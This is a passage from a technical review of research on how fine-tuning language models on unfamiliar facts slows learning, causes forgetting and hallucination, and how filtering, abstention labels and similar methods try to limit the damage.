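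This experiment used one model, one learning rate (which controls how much each training step changes the weights) and five wordings of every question. It trained the model with LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of additional ones. Gekhman and colleagues used a different model, a different kind of fact and full fine-tuning, so the agreement between the two results is fairly strong evidence that the head start is real.

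### Measuring unfamiliarity in bits

The loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, also measures how unfamiliar an answer is. If the model gives the correct answer a probability of p, then

surprise = −log₂ p

Donoway and colleagues interpret this number in the standard way, as the length in bits of the shortest message that would convey the answer to someone who has the same model. An answer with a probability of 1/2 takes 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/1000 takes about 10. If a model had learned that Benedict is in an American county but not which one, it would spread its probability evenly over roughly 3,100 counties, and "Hubbard County" would take 11.6 bits.

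A surprising answer should take longer to learn because its probability has further to rise. Each time the model trains on an example, the push on the correct answer's score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that answer. This factor is 0.67 when p is 1/3 and 0.999 when p is 1/1000, so the push on the less likely answer is only about 1.5 times as strong. But its odds must double about ten times to reach an even chance, while the odds of the likelier answer must double only once. If each answer's score could move independently of the others, the number of repetitions a fact needs would grow roughly in line with its surprise in bits, so a one-in-a-million answer would take about twice as long as a one-in-a-thousand answer.

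The disease codes allow a rough check of how much of the gap surprise explains. The vocabulary has 18,961 terms, so a code guessed blindly carries 14.2 bits of surprise. A code that appeared in one to four of the 50 samples has a probability of about 2% to 8%, which is 5.6 to 3.6 bits. If learning time is proportional to surprise, a completely unfamiliar code should take 2.5 to 3.9 times as long to learn as one of these. The measured ratio was 3.4, and would have been somewhat higher if the model had trained long enough to learn the rest. The agreement may be partly luck, because the model doesn't guess blindly among all the codes, but it suggests that surprise accounts for much of the gap.

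Known questions have another advantage that the bits don't measure. A pretrained model that already links Ernest Holmes to Science of Mind only needs to learn to reply to a question with a short answer. Every example in the training set teaches this, so the model practises it more than 61,000 times in ten epochs. It sees each Unknown fact only ten times, and the other examples hardly help with it. Donoway and colleagues also describe learning a format as a brief early phase, separate from acquiring a capability.

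### Confident guesses about strangers

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, invented all their facts to avoid the problem of labelling what a model knows. They trained small models from scratch on biographies of imaginary people, each with a unique name and six attributes: date of birth, place of birth, university, subject of study, employer and current city. A program inserted each person's details into sentence templates and shuffled the sentences. For each person, it held back five of the 25 templates for each attribute so that the researchers could test the model on wordings it had never seen with that name.

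There were 800 possible cities, 500 companies, 200 universities and 100 subjects. A model that had learned these lists but knew nothing about a particular person would therefore need just under 10 bits per attribute on average. The researchers call this the no-knowledge baseline, because a model can beat it only by knowing something about individuals.

The models reached the baseline very quickly, stayed there for a while, and then began to learn about individuals. The length of this plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people in the data. Zucchet and colleagues trace the plateau to attention, the mechanism a model uses to draw on earlier words when predicting the next one. To learn where somebody studied, the model must look back at the name. Until it does so reliably, the correction for a wrong university spreads over irrelevant words and little of it reaches the name. To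 test this, they trained a new model using the attention patterns of one that had finished training, and the plateau disappeared.

A model being fine-tuned already has these attention patterns, and they barely changed during fine-tuning on new people, so something else must slow its learning. Zucchet and colleagues point to the model's overconfidence about people it has never seen. Given an unfamiliar name, it confidently gives specific wrong answers and scores worse than the baseline of treating every city as roughly equally likely. This overconfidence appeared as soon as the model began to learn about the people in its training data.

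A model with no preference among 800 cities has a loss of 9.6 bits on the right one. If it is 90% sure of a wrong city and spreads the remaining 10% evenly over the rest, its loss is 13 bits. Training must first undo the wrong guess. During the first few hundred training updates, the fine-tuned model learned very little about the new people and quickly lost much of what it knew about the old ones. With further training, it did learn about the new people.

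Overconfidence is a plausible cause, but the researchers never fine-tuned a model without it, so they couldn't measure how much of the delay it explains. In the example above, it adds only about a third to the surprise. In another experiment, they trained a model on one group of strangers after another, and each new group became easier to learn until the learning rate fell too low. They attribute this to better attention patterns. So a model can get better at learning about strangers even while it is learning to guess about them.

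They also ran a version of the Known and Unknown comparison in which they knew what the model had seen. A model trained on 128,000 people, 8,000 of whom appeared eight times as often as the others, got about 50% of the less common people's attributes right. Fine-tuning on these less common people raised the figure to nearly 70% and caused no sudden drop in accuracy elsewhere.

### Slow compared with what?

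Saying that a model struggles to learn facts through fine-tuning suggests that it learns them more easily in pretraining, which Gekhman and colleagues didn't test. They compared Known facts with Unknown ones, and the Known facts had an advantage because the model had already encountered them in pretraining, possibly hundreds of times.

The biographies suggest that learning from scratch also takes many repetitions. In one run, Zucchet and colleagues trained a model on 83,000 people for 16,000 updates of 128 biographies each, or about 25 biographies per person. By the end, it got 97.7% of the attributes right. That is the same order of magnitude as for PaLM 2, which had learned few of its Unknown facts after five to ten repetitions and all of them after 50. The comparison is loose, because the biography model had only 44 million weights and a much higher peak learning rate. Still, it gives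 no reason to think that fine-tuning needs far more repetitions per fact than pretraining does.

Any such comparison depends heavily on the learning rate. Gekhman and colleagues used 0.00001 for their main runs and reached the same conclusions at rates ten times higher and ten times lower. This supports their finding about the order in which the model learned the facts, but the number of epochs depends on the setting. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) reported much faster learning in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*. They taught a 4-billion-weight version of Alibaba's Qwen3 one invented fact at a time, such as that a metal called Zorvathine melts when it is cooled below −10 °C, at a learning rate of 0.0002. After 24 adjustments on a single fact, the model could usually answer direct questions about it. Qwen3 was learning one fact at a high learning rate,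 whereas PaLM 2 had to fit thousands of unrelated facts at once with small adjustments.

PaLM 2 also saw each fact in only one wording, and O'Neill and colleagues found that varied wordings help a model use a new fact. Because every fact appeared once per epoch, the experiment can't separate the effect of more repetitions from the effect of longer training.

The facts were real, and unknown real facts tend to concern more obscure people and places than known ones. That obscurity may slow learning regardless of whether the model has seen the fact before. Invented facts could separate the two effects, and models can certainly learn them in full, since Kaplan and colleagues got a model to learn a million. But their study wasn't designed to compare how quickly models learn real and invented facts of equal difficulty.

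Gekhman and colleagues also did not vary the size of the model, because labelling the questions for even one model took so much computation. The three phases in the biography experiments appeared in models with 44 million to 400 million weights, and the replication by Kaplan and colleagues reached 8 billion, so it is unclear how quickly the largest current models learn an unfamiliar fact. Larger models might have fewer facts to learn from scratch, since they encode more in pretraining, but we can infer little from this about how quickly they learn the rest.

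The curves also depend on what counts as learning. Gekhman and colleagues counted a fact as fitted once the model produced the answer. *The Future of Facts* (2026) reports that models become able to produce a fact and to recognise it as true at different points in training, in the same order across model families and sizes. A curve that tracks only production could therefore miss part of what the model has learned about an Unknown fact.

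### Do newly taught facts last?

Chen, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Continual Memorization of Factoids in Language Models*, tested whether a model retains newly learned facts after further training. They trained the 8-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3 on 2,000 unfamiliar facts until it got all of them right. Then they trained it on a different dataset and tested it again on the original facts. The facts came from trivia questions, questions about obscure subjects, and random pairs of eight-character strings, which could not have appeared in its pretraining data.

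| Facts taught first (all at 100%) | Still correct after training on other facts | Still correct after training on chat, code or maths |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions | 39.8% | 57.9% |
| Questions about obscure subjects | 47.0% | 58.4% |
| Random pairs | 13.5% | 38.9% |

These are averages over several datasets, and the results varied widely. Training on one set of facts, called LAMA, cut the trivia score to 4.3%. Training on one set of maths problems left it at 87.6%, while training on another left it at 9.4%. The contrast between facts and other material therefore holds on average but doesn't reliably predict the effect of a particular dataset. The effect also varied by model. After training on the same three sets of other facts, Llama 3 kept 37.8% of its trivia answers and a model from Mistral kept 83.2%, though both lost most of the random pairs.

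Some of the lost facts seem to have remained in the weights. When Chen and colleagues mixed a tenth of the original facts into later training on chat, code and maths, average accuracy on the original facts rose from 40.1% to 83.9%. They infer that the model had kept associations it could no longer retrieve. Accuracy also improved greatly without replaying the original facts. Adding random strings of words to the first stage and general text to the second raised the trivia score after training on other facts from 39.8% to 88.9%, and the score for random pairs from 13.5% to 53.2%. For Mistral's model, which had forgotten less trivia, the same method slightly lowered the trivia score.

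O'Neill and colleagues taught Qwen3 a sequence of 20 invented facts, then asked about the first 19. The model answered 1% of the questions correctly when they had taught each fact by repeating one statement, and 46% when they had used 24 varied examples of each fact. On a second set of invented facts, the corresponding scores were 2.9% and 36.8%.

To test whether varied examples make a model store a fact more firmly, O'Neill and colleagues taught it a fact in one of two styles, then ten more facts in either the same style or the other.

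| How they taught the first fact | Ten later facts taught by repetition | Ten later facts taught with varied examples |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

The figures are the share of questions about the first fact that the model still answered correctly. The method used to teach the first fact had no clear effect on this share, but the method used to teach the later facts had a large effect. O'Neill and colleagues warn that repeating a statement changes the weights more than the same number of varied examples does, which may partly explain why varied teaching does less harm. Even with varied teaching, the model's average score on unrelated maths, general-knowledge and formatting questions fell from 81.0% to 62.3% after 20 facts.

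O'Neill and colleagues also checked whether the forgotten facts had left a trace. They measured the probability the model gave to a sentence stating each fact before teaching, after teaching, and again at the end. In 54 cases of teaching by repetition, the model could no longer answer any question about the fact, yet the sentence had kept a median of 69% of the increase in log probability from teaching. About two-thirds of the model's wrong answers in these cases contained material from a fact it had learned later. A taught fact can thus end up much like the pretraining facts that a model has encoded but cannot recall, although they did not show that the forgotten answers could be recovered.

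## Does learning unfamiliar facts make a model hallucinate more?

In those experiments, the models lost facts that researchers had only just taught them. New facts might also damage what a model learned in pretraining. To test this, Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned copies of PaLM 2 on sets of 6,142 questions in which the share of Unknown ones ranged from none to all. They tested each copy on about 10,500 other questions, whose subjects and answers never appeared in the fine-tuning sets. The more Unknown questions a set contained, the worse the copy did on the test, and longer training usually lowered the score further. The largest drop was about 14 points.

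### Useless or harmful?

Every set was the same size, so a set with more Unknown questions had fewer Known ones, and the copies trained on it might have done worse only for that reason. To find out, Gekhman and colleagues deleted the Unknown questions from each set without replacing them and trained new copies on the rest.

Deleting the Unknown questions made almost no difference when training stopped at the peak of development accuracy. By then a model had fitted few of them, so they had not yet changed it much. After 50 epochs, models trained on the full sets did clearly worse than models trained on only the Known questions, and the gap grew in proportion to the share of Unknown questions. The models trained on only Known questions lost very little between early stopping and epoch 50, so long training alone can't explain the damage.

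Kaplan and colleagues found the same pattern in a smaller and newer model, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion weights. They trained it on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown questions and tested it on other HighlyKnown facts. Accuracy on these facts peaked at 93%, fell by about 15 points while the model learned the Unknown answers, and levelled off once it had learned them. A copy trained on the HighlyKnown questions alone finished at 95.8%. Larger models from Alibaba and Meta behaved the same way.

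### The price of a new fact

Gekhman and colleagues recorded test accuracy after every epoch of every run, along with how many Known and Unknown training questions the model had fitted by then. They fitted a straight-line equation to the results:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (Known questions fitted / all training questions) − 8.3 × (Unknown questions fitted / all training questions)

The equation explains 86% of the variation in test accuracy (R² = 0.86). Fitting a Known question raises accuracy by nearly as much as fitting an Unknown one lowers it.

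For a training set that is half Known and half Unknown, the equation predicts an accuracy of 36.9 + 7.3 × 0.5 − 8.3 × 0.05, or 40.1%, when the model has fitted all the Known questions and a tenth of the Unknown ones. When it has fitted all the Unknown ones too, the prediction is 36.4%, a fall of 3.7 points. In the real run, accuracy fell 4.2 points, from 43.0% at early stopping to 38.8% at epoch 50. The equation gets the size of the fall about right, although both of its estimates are two or three points too low. Some error is expected because one line has to fit every mixture at every stage of training.

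The high R² should be read with some caution because successive epochs of one run are not independent measurements. The number of Unknown questions fitted also rises with training time, and a regression alone can't separate their effects. The experiment that deleted the Unknown questions is better evidence of cause, and the regression adds an estimate of the size of the harm.

### Which answers disappear?

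The damage is clearest in the copy of PaLM 2 trained only on Unknown questions. The table shows how many test questions it answered correctly in each SliCK category.

| Test questions | At early stopping | After 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 95.6% | 55.8% |
| MaybeKnown | 52.9% | 36.6% |
| WeaklyKnown | 6.5% | 12.2% |
| Unknown | 0.6% | 3.2% |
| All | 37.5% | 25.8% |

Before fine-tuning, the model answered the HighlyKnown questions correctly under all ten prompts. After 50 epochs on unrelated facts, it missed more than 40% of them. Based on the size of each category, it lost about 1,420 correct answers among the two better-known groups and gained about 200 among the other two.

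Training on WeaklyKnown questions did similar but milder damage, cutting accuracy on HighlyKnown questions from 95.0% to 73.5%. Training on MaybeKnown questions did almost no damage. The harm therefore seems to grow as the training facts become less familiar, with no sharp boundary at the Unknown category.

Gekhman and colleagues also tested the copies on seven kinds of question that were absent from training, such as who founded an organisation or who wrote a book. They had reserved twelve kinds but dropped five that were too close to the training questions. For example, where somebody died may be related to where they were born, which was a training question. Accuracy on the seven kinds fell by up to 6 points, compared with 14 on the kinds the copies had trained on. In the regression for the seven kinds, fitted Unknown questions had a coefficient of −3.0, compared with −8.3 for the trained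 kinds. A large model can answer far more than 6,142 questions, so even if it lost only a few per cent of them, it could lose more facts than it gained from the training.

They interpret this spread to unrelated questions as evidence that the model had learned to answer without grounds. General damage to the model's stored facts could also cause the spread, and the next section compares the possible causes.

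How the unfamiliar facts are distributed also matters. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, invented people and gave each one a birth year, a death year, a university and a subject of study. They further pretrained a small Qwen model on facts about some of these people, so they knew exactly which facts it had seen. Then they fine-tuned it on questions about all four attributes. In one version, every question about one attribute concerned people who were not in that pretraining data, while questions about the other three concerned people who were. Accuracy on that attribute for familiar people fell by more than half. Accuracy on the other attributes and on real-world questions fell too, but by less.

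When Dang and colleagues made only some of the questions about an attribute unfamiliar, the damage was mild at first and became severe once most of them were unfamiliar. When they also removed the familiar questions about that attribute, the damage was severe even with few unfamiliar ones. A dataset with few new facts can therefore still do serious harm if all its questions about one attribute are unfamiliar.

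Their result also weakens the case for early stopping as a complete remedy. The harm was already large after three epochs, a typical length in practice. The models had probably not learned many of the new facts by then, since Dang and colleagues used a separate 20-epoch schedule to let a model acquire most of them. PaLM 2, by contrast, suffered little before it fitted its Unknown questions. One difference is that PaLM 2's mixed training sets included familiar and unfamiliar questions of every kind.

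### Rare facts do harm even if the model has seen them

In *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction from Language Models*, Kazemi, Mittal and Ramachandran (2023) reported that fine-tuning on one set of facts can worsen a model's predictions about others so much that the harm outweighs the benefit. In *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*, Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024) later asked whether the popularity of the training facts matters.

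One experiment used only questions about countries, sports and occupations whose answers were the USA, soccer or actor, the most common answer of each kind. The questions were split in half by how popular their subjects were. For instance, the popular half included a question about which country Chrysler is in, and the obscure half included the same question about a place called Robinson. The halves had the same kinds of question and the same answers, and differed only in their subjects. The test questions had other answers, so a model couldn't score well by repeating "soccer". The pretrained model answered 20.1% of the test questions correctly without fine-tuning, 37.4% after training on the obscure half, and 44.5% after training on the popular half.

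Training on obscure facts still helped a lot, because it taught the model to answer questions, but it helped about 7 points less than training on popular facts. Gekhman and colleagues' results show a similar gap at early stopping, where the model trained on Unknown questions scored 37.5% and the one trained on MaybeKnown questions scored 43.6%. Unfamiliar facts can thus be harmless when added to familiar ones but still be a poor substitute for them.

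Ghosal and colleagues found that the two fine-tuned models were about equal on the most popular fifth of the test questions, and that the gap widened as the questions became more obscure. If the popular half had helped only because its questions resembled the popular test questions, its advantage should have been largest on those. In larger sets of real questions, training on a random half of the data worked nearly as well as training on the popular half, so some familiar facts can offset many obscure ones.

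They also trained a small model from scratch on artificial facts, to control what it had seen. Every fine-tuning fact had appeared in pretraining, and the model could reproduce all of them in their original form. Fine-tuning on the facts that were most frequent in pretraining still led to about 10% better accuracy than fine-tuning on the rarest ones. More pretraining narrowed the gap. Fine-tuning on facts the model has stored only weakly is therefore enough to cause the harm.

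### Hallucination or forgetting?

Gekhman and colleagues use test accuracy as a proxy for hallucination. Because the training and test facts don't overlap, a difference in score between two fine-tuned models comes mostly from questions that the original model could answer. They define a wrong answer to such a question as a hallucination.

They acknowledge in a footnote that the model may still encode the answer but produce something else, or may have lost the answer altogether. Their tests group the two together. Kaplan and colleagues prefer to call the whole effect "factual forgetting", which they distinguish from errors about facts that a model never learned. The name fits the measurements, which record answers that a model used to give and no longer does, but it can mislead if it suggests that the facts are gone from the weights, which neither set of measurements shows.

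These accuracy tests could not detect whether training on unfamiliar facts makes a model more likely to invent an answer when it doesn't know one. In the half-and-half run, PaLM 2 never declined to answer a test question. It was wrong on at least 96% of Unknown questions whatever it had trained on, so its wrong answers there could hardly increase. Schulman and Goldberg's conjecture was partly about what a model does when it lacks the answer, and testing that requires a model that can decline to answer.

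Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, supplied such a test. They reasoned that a model can't easily link an unfamiliar question to its answer, but can still reduce its loss by learning what answers to unfamiliar questions tend to look like. The best such blind guess is

P_unf = the distribution P that minimises Σ L(P, sᵢ), summed over the unfamiliar training examples

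where sᵢ is the target answer for example i and L is the loss. In supervised fine-tuning, P_unf is simply how often each answer occurs among the unfamiliar examples. They predicted that a fine-tuned model would fall back on this guess whenever a new question was unfamiliar.

To check the prediction, they fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2 on multiple-choice exam questions. In one training set, the correct answers to unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In another, half were B and half were C. On familiar test questions, both models favoured the correct letter. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's answers moved towards an even spread, and the second model's moved towards B and C.

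They then replaced the answers to some trivia questions with "I don't know". When they did this for the unfamiliar questions, the model said "I don't know" more often as test questions became less familiar. When they relabelled the same number of questions at random, the model abstained about equally often on familiar and unfamiliar questions, so the pattern depended on which questions were relabelled.

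Goldberg had argued that truthfulness requires reinforcement learning, and Kang and colleagues tested that as well. They gave a model 2 points for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one. The model guessed on unfamiliar questions when abstaining also scored −3, but abstained when abstaining scored 0. An answer with probability p of being right earns 2p − 3(1 − p) = 5p − 3 points on average, so guessing scores higher than abstaining for 0 points only if p is above 0.6. Whether reinforcement learning encourages guessing therefore depends on the rewards, and supervised fine-tuning can also discourage guessing with suitable labels.

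These experiments support one part of the conjecture, that a model learns how to handle unfamiliar questions from the unfamiliar examples in its training data. They don't explain why PaLM 2 got questions wrong that it had reliably answered correctly before.

### Filtering and "I don't know"

The simplest remedy is to delete the unfamiliar examples before training. In Gekhman and colleagues' experiments, this did not hurt performance at early stopping, and it prevented most of the damage from further training. They report that Meta's developers used the same idea in fine-tuning the Llama 3 models, keeping the examples consistent with what the models knew from pretraining.

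Filtering takes a lot of compute, however, because it requires testing what the model knows, and SliCK needs 170 answers per question to do this. Early stopping takes much less, but Gekhman and colleagues warn that it may work poorly when a dataset mixes many tasks, because the best stopping point may differ by task. Filtering also removes unfamiliar examples that could teach a model to admit ignorance.

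They tried using that material too. In the half-and-half set, they kept every Unknown question but changed its answer to "I don't know". Accuracy on the questions that the model chose to answer was then 61.8% at early stopping and still 61.8% after 50 epochs. The share it answered fell slightly, from 58.7% to 55.6%. Multiplying these figures gives the outcome over all test questions:

| Training set and stopping point | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
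|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers, early stopping | 43.0% | 57.0% | 0% |
| Original answers, 50 epochs | 38.8% | 61.2% | 0% |
| Unknown relabelled, early stopping | 36.3% | 22.4% | 41.3% |
| Unknown relabelled, 50 epochs | 34.4% | 21.2% | 44.4% |

Relabelling removed more than half of the wrong answers and a smaller number of right ones. Only about a third of the test questions were Unknown, so the model must also have declined to answer some Known ones. It probably knew many of those answers only weakly, but it would otherwise have got some of them right. Whether relabelling is worthwhile depends on how much worse a false answer is than no answer.

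### Long answers

Ordinary fine-tuning data contains few bare trivia questions, so Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned the small Qwen model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a collection of instructions and responses in which most facts appear in passing. Accuracy on held-out facts rose at first, then fell 7.4 points from its peak, ending 2.6 points below where it started. The effect also occurs in realistic data, but it is smaller.

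Long answers need a different measure of truthfulness, and most studies use FActScore. It splits a text into single claims, checks each one against a source such as Wikipedia, and reports the share that the source supports. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) used it in *FLAME* to score biographies by the 7-billion-weight Llama 2. The pretrained model scored 39.1% on its own and 55.4% when they placed relevant documents in its prompt. They fine-tuned one copy on biographies that the model had written with documents and another on biographies that it had written without them. The copy trained on the more accurate biographies scored lower, at 35.7% against 37.9%.

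That gap is small, but it became much larger in preference training, which trains a model to favour one of two answers. When the favoured biography came from the model with documents and the rejected one from the model without, the score fell to 23.5%. The number of false claims per biography rose from 23.7 to 34.9, while the number of true ones barely changed. The model had apparently learned to write in as much detail as someone who has looked things up. When both biographies came from the model without documents and the favoured one was the one with the higher FActScore, the score rose to 41.6%.

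Lin and colleagues concluded that a model should learn factual answers from its own output. They fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on human-written answers to requests such as writing a story, and on the pretrained model's own answers to factual requests. Its score on biographies was 49.5%, compared with 44.7% when all the answers were human-written, and it followed instructions about as well.

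*Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of matching training answers to what a model already knows, an approach it calls knowledge-aligned fine-tuning. The experiments used the 4-billion-weight version of Qwen3 and 3,468 prompts with human-written answers from Open Assistant, a crowdsourced collection of conversations.

Their main method, Recall Rewrite, applies a test like SliCK to every claim in an answer. A stronger model, GPT-5 mini, splits the answer into claims and writes five questions about each claim that requires factual knowledge. The pretrained Qwen3 answers each question twice, and GPT-5 mini judges whether each reply supports or contradicts the claim. A claim counts as known if at least two of the five questions get a supporting reply and no more than two get a contradicting one. About 79% of the factual claims passed. GPT-5 mini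 then rewrites the answer without the claims that failed, or replaces it with a refusal if too little is left.

They tested the models on 500 biographies and on WildHalu, a set of 500 real people, places and other subjects, about half of which have no Wikipedia page. The first column of the table lists each model's training data.

| Training answers | WildHalu claims supported | Biography claims supported | Number of supported biography claims | Biographies refused |
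|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original human-written answers | 76.6% | 36.0% | 5,061 | 4 |
| The model's own answers (FLAME) | 73.0% | 34.0% | 5,066 | 6 |
| The model's own answers, checked against Wikipedia | 80.1% | 42.3% | 3,663 | 6 |
| Original answers without claims the model finds improbable | 81.2% | 45.1% | 5,043 | 3 |
| Recall Rewrite | 84.2% | 56.2% | 2,561 | 252 |

FLAME's method didn't help here, perhaps because it trains the model on its own answers, and a pretrained model with 4 billion weights makes many false claims in those answers.

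Recall Rewrite produced by far the largest improvement, partly by making the model decline to write half of the biographies. The biography score rose from 34.1% to 76.4%, but Becker and colleagues' version of FActScore counts a refusal as fully accurate. Without the 252 refusals, the average would be about 52%. The claim counts are more informative. Unsupported claims fell from roughly 9,000 to 2,000, and supported claims fell by half. Deleting improbable claims removed about a third of the unsupported claims and almost none of the supported ones, so it may suit users who want an answer every time.

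Most of the refusals involved people about whom the ordinary fine-tuned model had made false claims. On a test with made-up concepts, Recall Rewrite raised the share of unanswerable questions the model refused from 43.9% to 66.3%. The model also refused more answerable questions. Its scores on coding, mathematics, instruction-following and common misconceptions averaged 68.9%, compared with 69.8% for ordinary fine-tuning.

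These comparisons change several things at once, including the length of the answers, so Becker and colleagues ran a more controlled test. They built three training sets with the same prompts and the same 302 refusals, and varied only the share of factual claims in the other answers that the model knew. When the model knew all of those claims, 51.8% of the claims in its biographies were supported, compared with 39.5% when it knew half and 39.1% when it knew none.

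Half a dose of unknown claims did as much harm as a full dose, whereas a linear effect like the one Gekhman and colleagues found would put the middle figure near 45%. Refusals followed the same pattern, at 214, 13 and 4, although every set contained the same number of examples of refusing. One explanation, in line with Kang and colleagues' results, is that a model learns to refuse when it lacks knowledge only if its other examples don't reward it for answering anyway. Answers in the fully known set contained more claims on average (16.5, against 13.8 and 12.6), which weakens the comparison, and Becker and colleagues tested only one model.

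Xu, Zheng and Song (2026), in *PRISM*, left the training answers intact and changed how strongly the model learns from them. Their method marks the passages of an answer that state facts and gives each sentence a risk score r between 0 (well supported) and 1. Where the model gives the next word of such a passage a probability p, training adds a penalty proportional to

r × (−log(1 − p))

The penalty grows quickly with the model's confidence: at r = 1, it is 0.7 when p is 0.5 and 2.3 when p is 0.9. It applies only if the word in the training answer is already the model's first choice and would remain so after the adjustment. The model therefore becomes less sure of a risky statement without learning a different one. Ordinary training continues alongside the penalty, which worked best with a weight of 0.1.

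Xu and colleagues compared PRISM with ordinary fine-tuning on three pretrained models. PRISM raised the average score on three factual tests from 74.0% to 74.5% for the 4-billion-weight Qwen3, from 73.0% to 75.7% for the 8-billion-weight version, and from 71.5% to 72.9% for Llama 3.1. General ability did not decline. They also tested NOVA, which deletes training examples unfamiliar to the model. It raised the factual average for both Qwen models but lowered it for Llama from 71.5% to 67.2%.

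PRISM's gains are modest, and the tests provide little evidence about stored knowledge. In the two trivia tests, the models received five retrieved passages with every question, and the third test checked whether an answer agreed with a text in the prompt. PRISM's risk scores also estimate how well supported a statement is, not whether the model knew it before training.

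## Why does learning new facts damage old ones?

Filtering out unfamiliar facts and stopping training early limit the damage but don't explain why it happens. The cause matters because it determines whether a model can learn new facts without damaging old ones, and whether the answers it stops giving are gone from its weights.

Kaplan and colleagues compare three possible causes. One, conjectured by Schulman and Goldberg, is that unfamiliar examples teach the model a general habit of answering without grounds. If so, the damage should depend on how many unfamiliar facts the model learns, not on what the names in them look like.

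Another possible explanation is limited storage. Weights can hold only so much information, so a model that is nearly full has to overwrite old facts to make room for new ones. If this is right, the damage should grow with the number of new facts and fall fairly evenly on the old ones.

The last possible cause is interference. A model doesn't keep each fact in a separate place, so changing the weights to teach it one fact also shifts its answers about similar subjects. If interference is the cause, new facts should damage the stored facts they resemble, and do almost no harm if they resemble none. More than one of these causes could operate at once, but their predictions differ enough to test.

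### A million invented places

Kaplan and colleagues tested them by teaching the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 which countries invented places are in. They made some of the names by recombining fragments of real place names, such as Bergadena from Bergamo and Pasadena, and discarded any that matched a real place. The other names were random identifiers such as Loc_fcfb46ee. They assigned each place a real country at random and used the same question for both kinds, so only the names differed. The number of new facts ranged from a thousand to a million.

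The model learned every new fact in every run. When the new facts used city-like names, its accuracy on held-out facts fell by several points after a thousand new facts and by 39 points after a million. When they used identifiers, accuracy fell by 0 to 4 points however many facts the model learned. Replacing the real countries in the answers with invented ones or random codes made little difference. Accuracy still fell by 38 to 41 points after a million facts with city-like names, and by 4 points after a million with identifiers.

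They then made intermediate kinds of names by replacing one or two fragments of each city-like name with pieces of identifiers. Before any fine-tuning, they measured the cosine similarity between the model's internal representations of each kind of name and of real cities. Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. They taught the model 10,000 facts with each kind of name.

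| Kind of name | Similarity to real cities before fine-tuning | Held-out accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| City-like, two fragments replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| City-like, one fragment replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| City-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

The damage rises with the similarity, as interference predicts. Because the researchers measured similarity in the pretrained model, fine-tuning can't have produced it.

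These results are strong evidence that a lack of storage isn't causing the forgetting here. Identifying one of about 200 countries takes 7.6 bits, so a million such facts need roughly 7.6 million bits. *Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho et al., 2026) estimates that modern language models can store 2 to 4 bits per weight. At that rate, Qwen can hold between 3 and 6 billion bits, and the million facts would fill well under 1% of that. Qwen also doesn't seem to have been full before fine-tuning, since it learned a million identifiers and forgot almost nothing.

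Storage capacity does matter for small models with very long pretraining. Marek and colleagues pretrained two models with 6 million weights each, one on 20 word fragments per weight and the other on 17,000, and then fine-tuned both on Spanish text. When fine-tuning included a penalty for changing earlier predictions, the lightly trained model improved at Spanish without getting worse at English, but the heavily trained one improved at Spanish only by getting worse at English. Developers now train some small models on as many as 60,000 fragments per weight, so a shortage of storage could add to the damage in those models. But Marek and colleagues measured how well the models predicted text, not whether they kept particular facts.

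The results also rule out a general habit of guessing that every unfamiliar fact strengthens equally, but a narrower habit is still possible. The model can easily tell Loc_fcfb46ee from the name of a city, so it might learn to guess only when it sees a string of that kind, which would not affect its answers to questions about Milan. Such a habit would also produce a graded effect. The wrong answers could help separate the two explanations, because guessing should produce generally plausible answers, whereas interference should produce answers that belong to the new facts. The wrong answers that O'Neill and colleagues traced mostly to later facts look more like interference.

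### How a fact about Bergadena changes an answer about Milan

Kaplan and colleagues explain interference with a simplified picture of how a model stores facts, called an associative memory. When the model reads "Milan", it computes a list of d numbers that represents the city. This list is the key, k. Each possible answer y has its own list of numbers, u, which determines how strongly the model's internal state favours that answer. The memory W stores each fact by multiplying its answer's list by its subject's key, and adds up the results:

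W = Σ u_answer(x) k_xᵀ, summed over all stored subjects x

To answer a question about x, the model gives every possible answer y a score and returns the answer with the highest:

s_y(x) = u_yᵀ W k_x

Substituting the first formula into the second shows that every stored fact contributes to the score in proportion to the overlap between its key and the key of the subject being queried. For Milan, the largest contribution comes from Milan's own entry, which points to Italy. Other cities contribute a little because their keys resemble Milan's.

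Suppose that fine-tuning now teaches the model that Bergadena is in Greece. The training procedure raises the score of the correct answer and lowers the score of every answer in proportion to the probability the model gives it. With a learning rate of η, one step changes the memory by

ΔW = η (u_Greece − ū) k_Bergadenaᵀ

where ū is the average of all the answer lists, weighted by the model's current probabilities. Once the model is certain of Greece, ū equals u_Greece and the changes stop.

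The same change affects Milan, because the model uses one memory for both. Greece's score for Milan changes by

u_Greeceᵀ ΔW k_Milan = η ⟨u_Greece, u_Greece − ū⟩ × ⟨k_Bergadena, k_Milan⟩

where the angle brackets stand for the overlap of two lists. The part before the multiplication sign depends only on the new fact and its answer. The part after it is the overlap between the two keys, and it determines how much of the change reaches Milan. If η is 0.1, the model starts with a 1% probability for Greece, and the answer lists don't overlap, then the first part is 0.099. An overlap of 0.71 raises Greece's score for Milan by 0.070, and an overlap of 0.45 raises it by 0.045.

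A single change of this size rarely matters. After thousands of new facts, though, Milan has received thousands of small pushes towards different countries. They partly cancel, as the steps of a random walk do, so the typical size of the total grows with the square root of their number. The model forgets Milan when some other country's score overtakes Italy's. Kaplan and colleagues approximate the probability of this as

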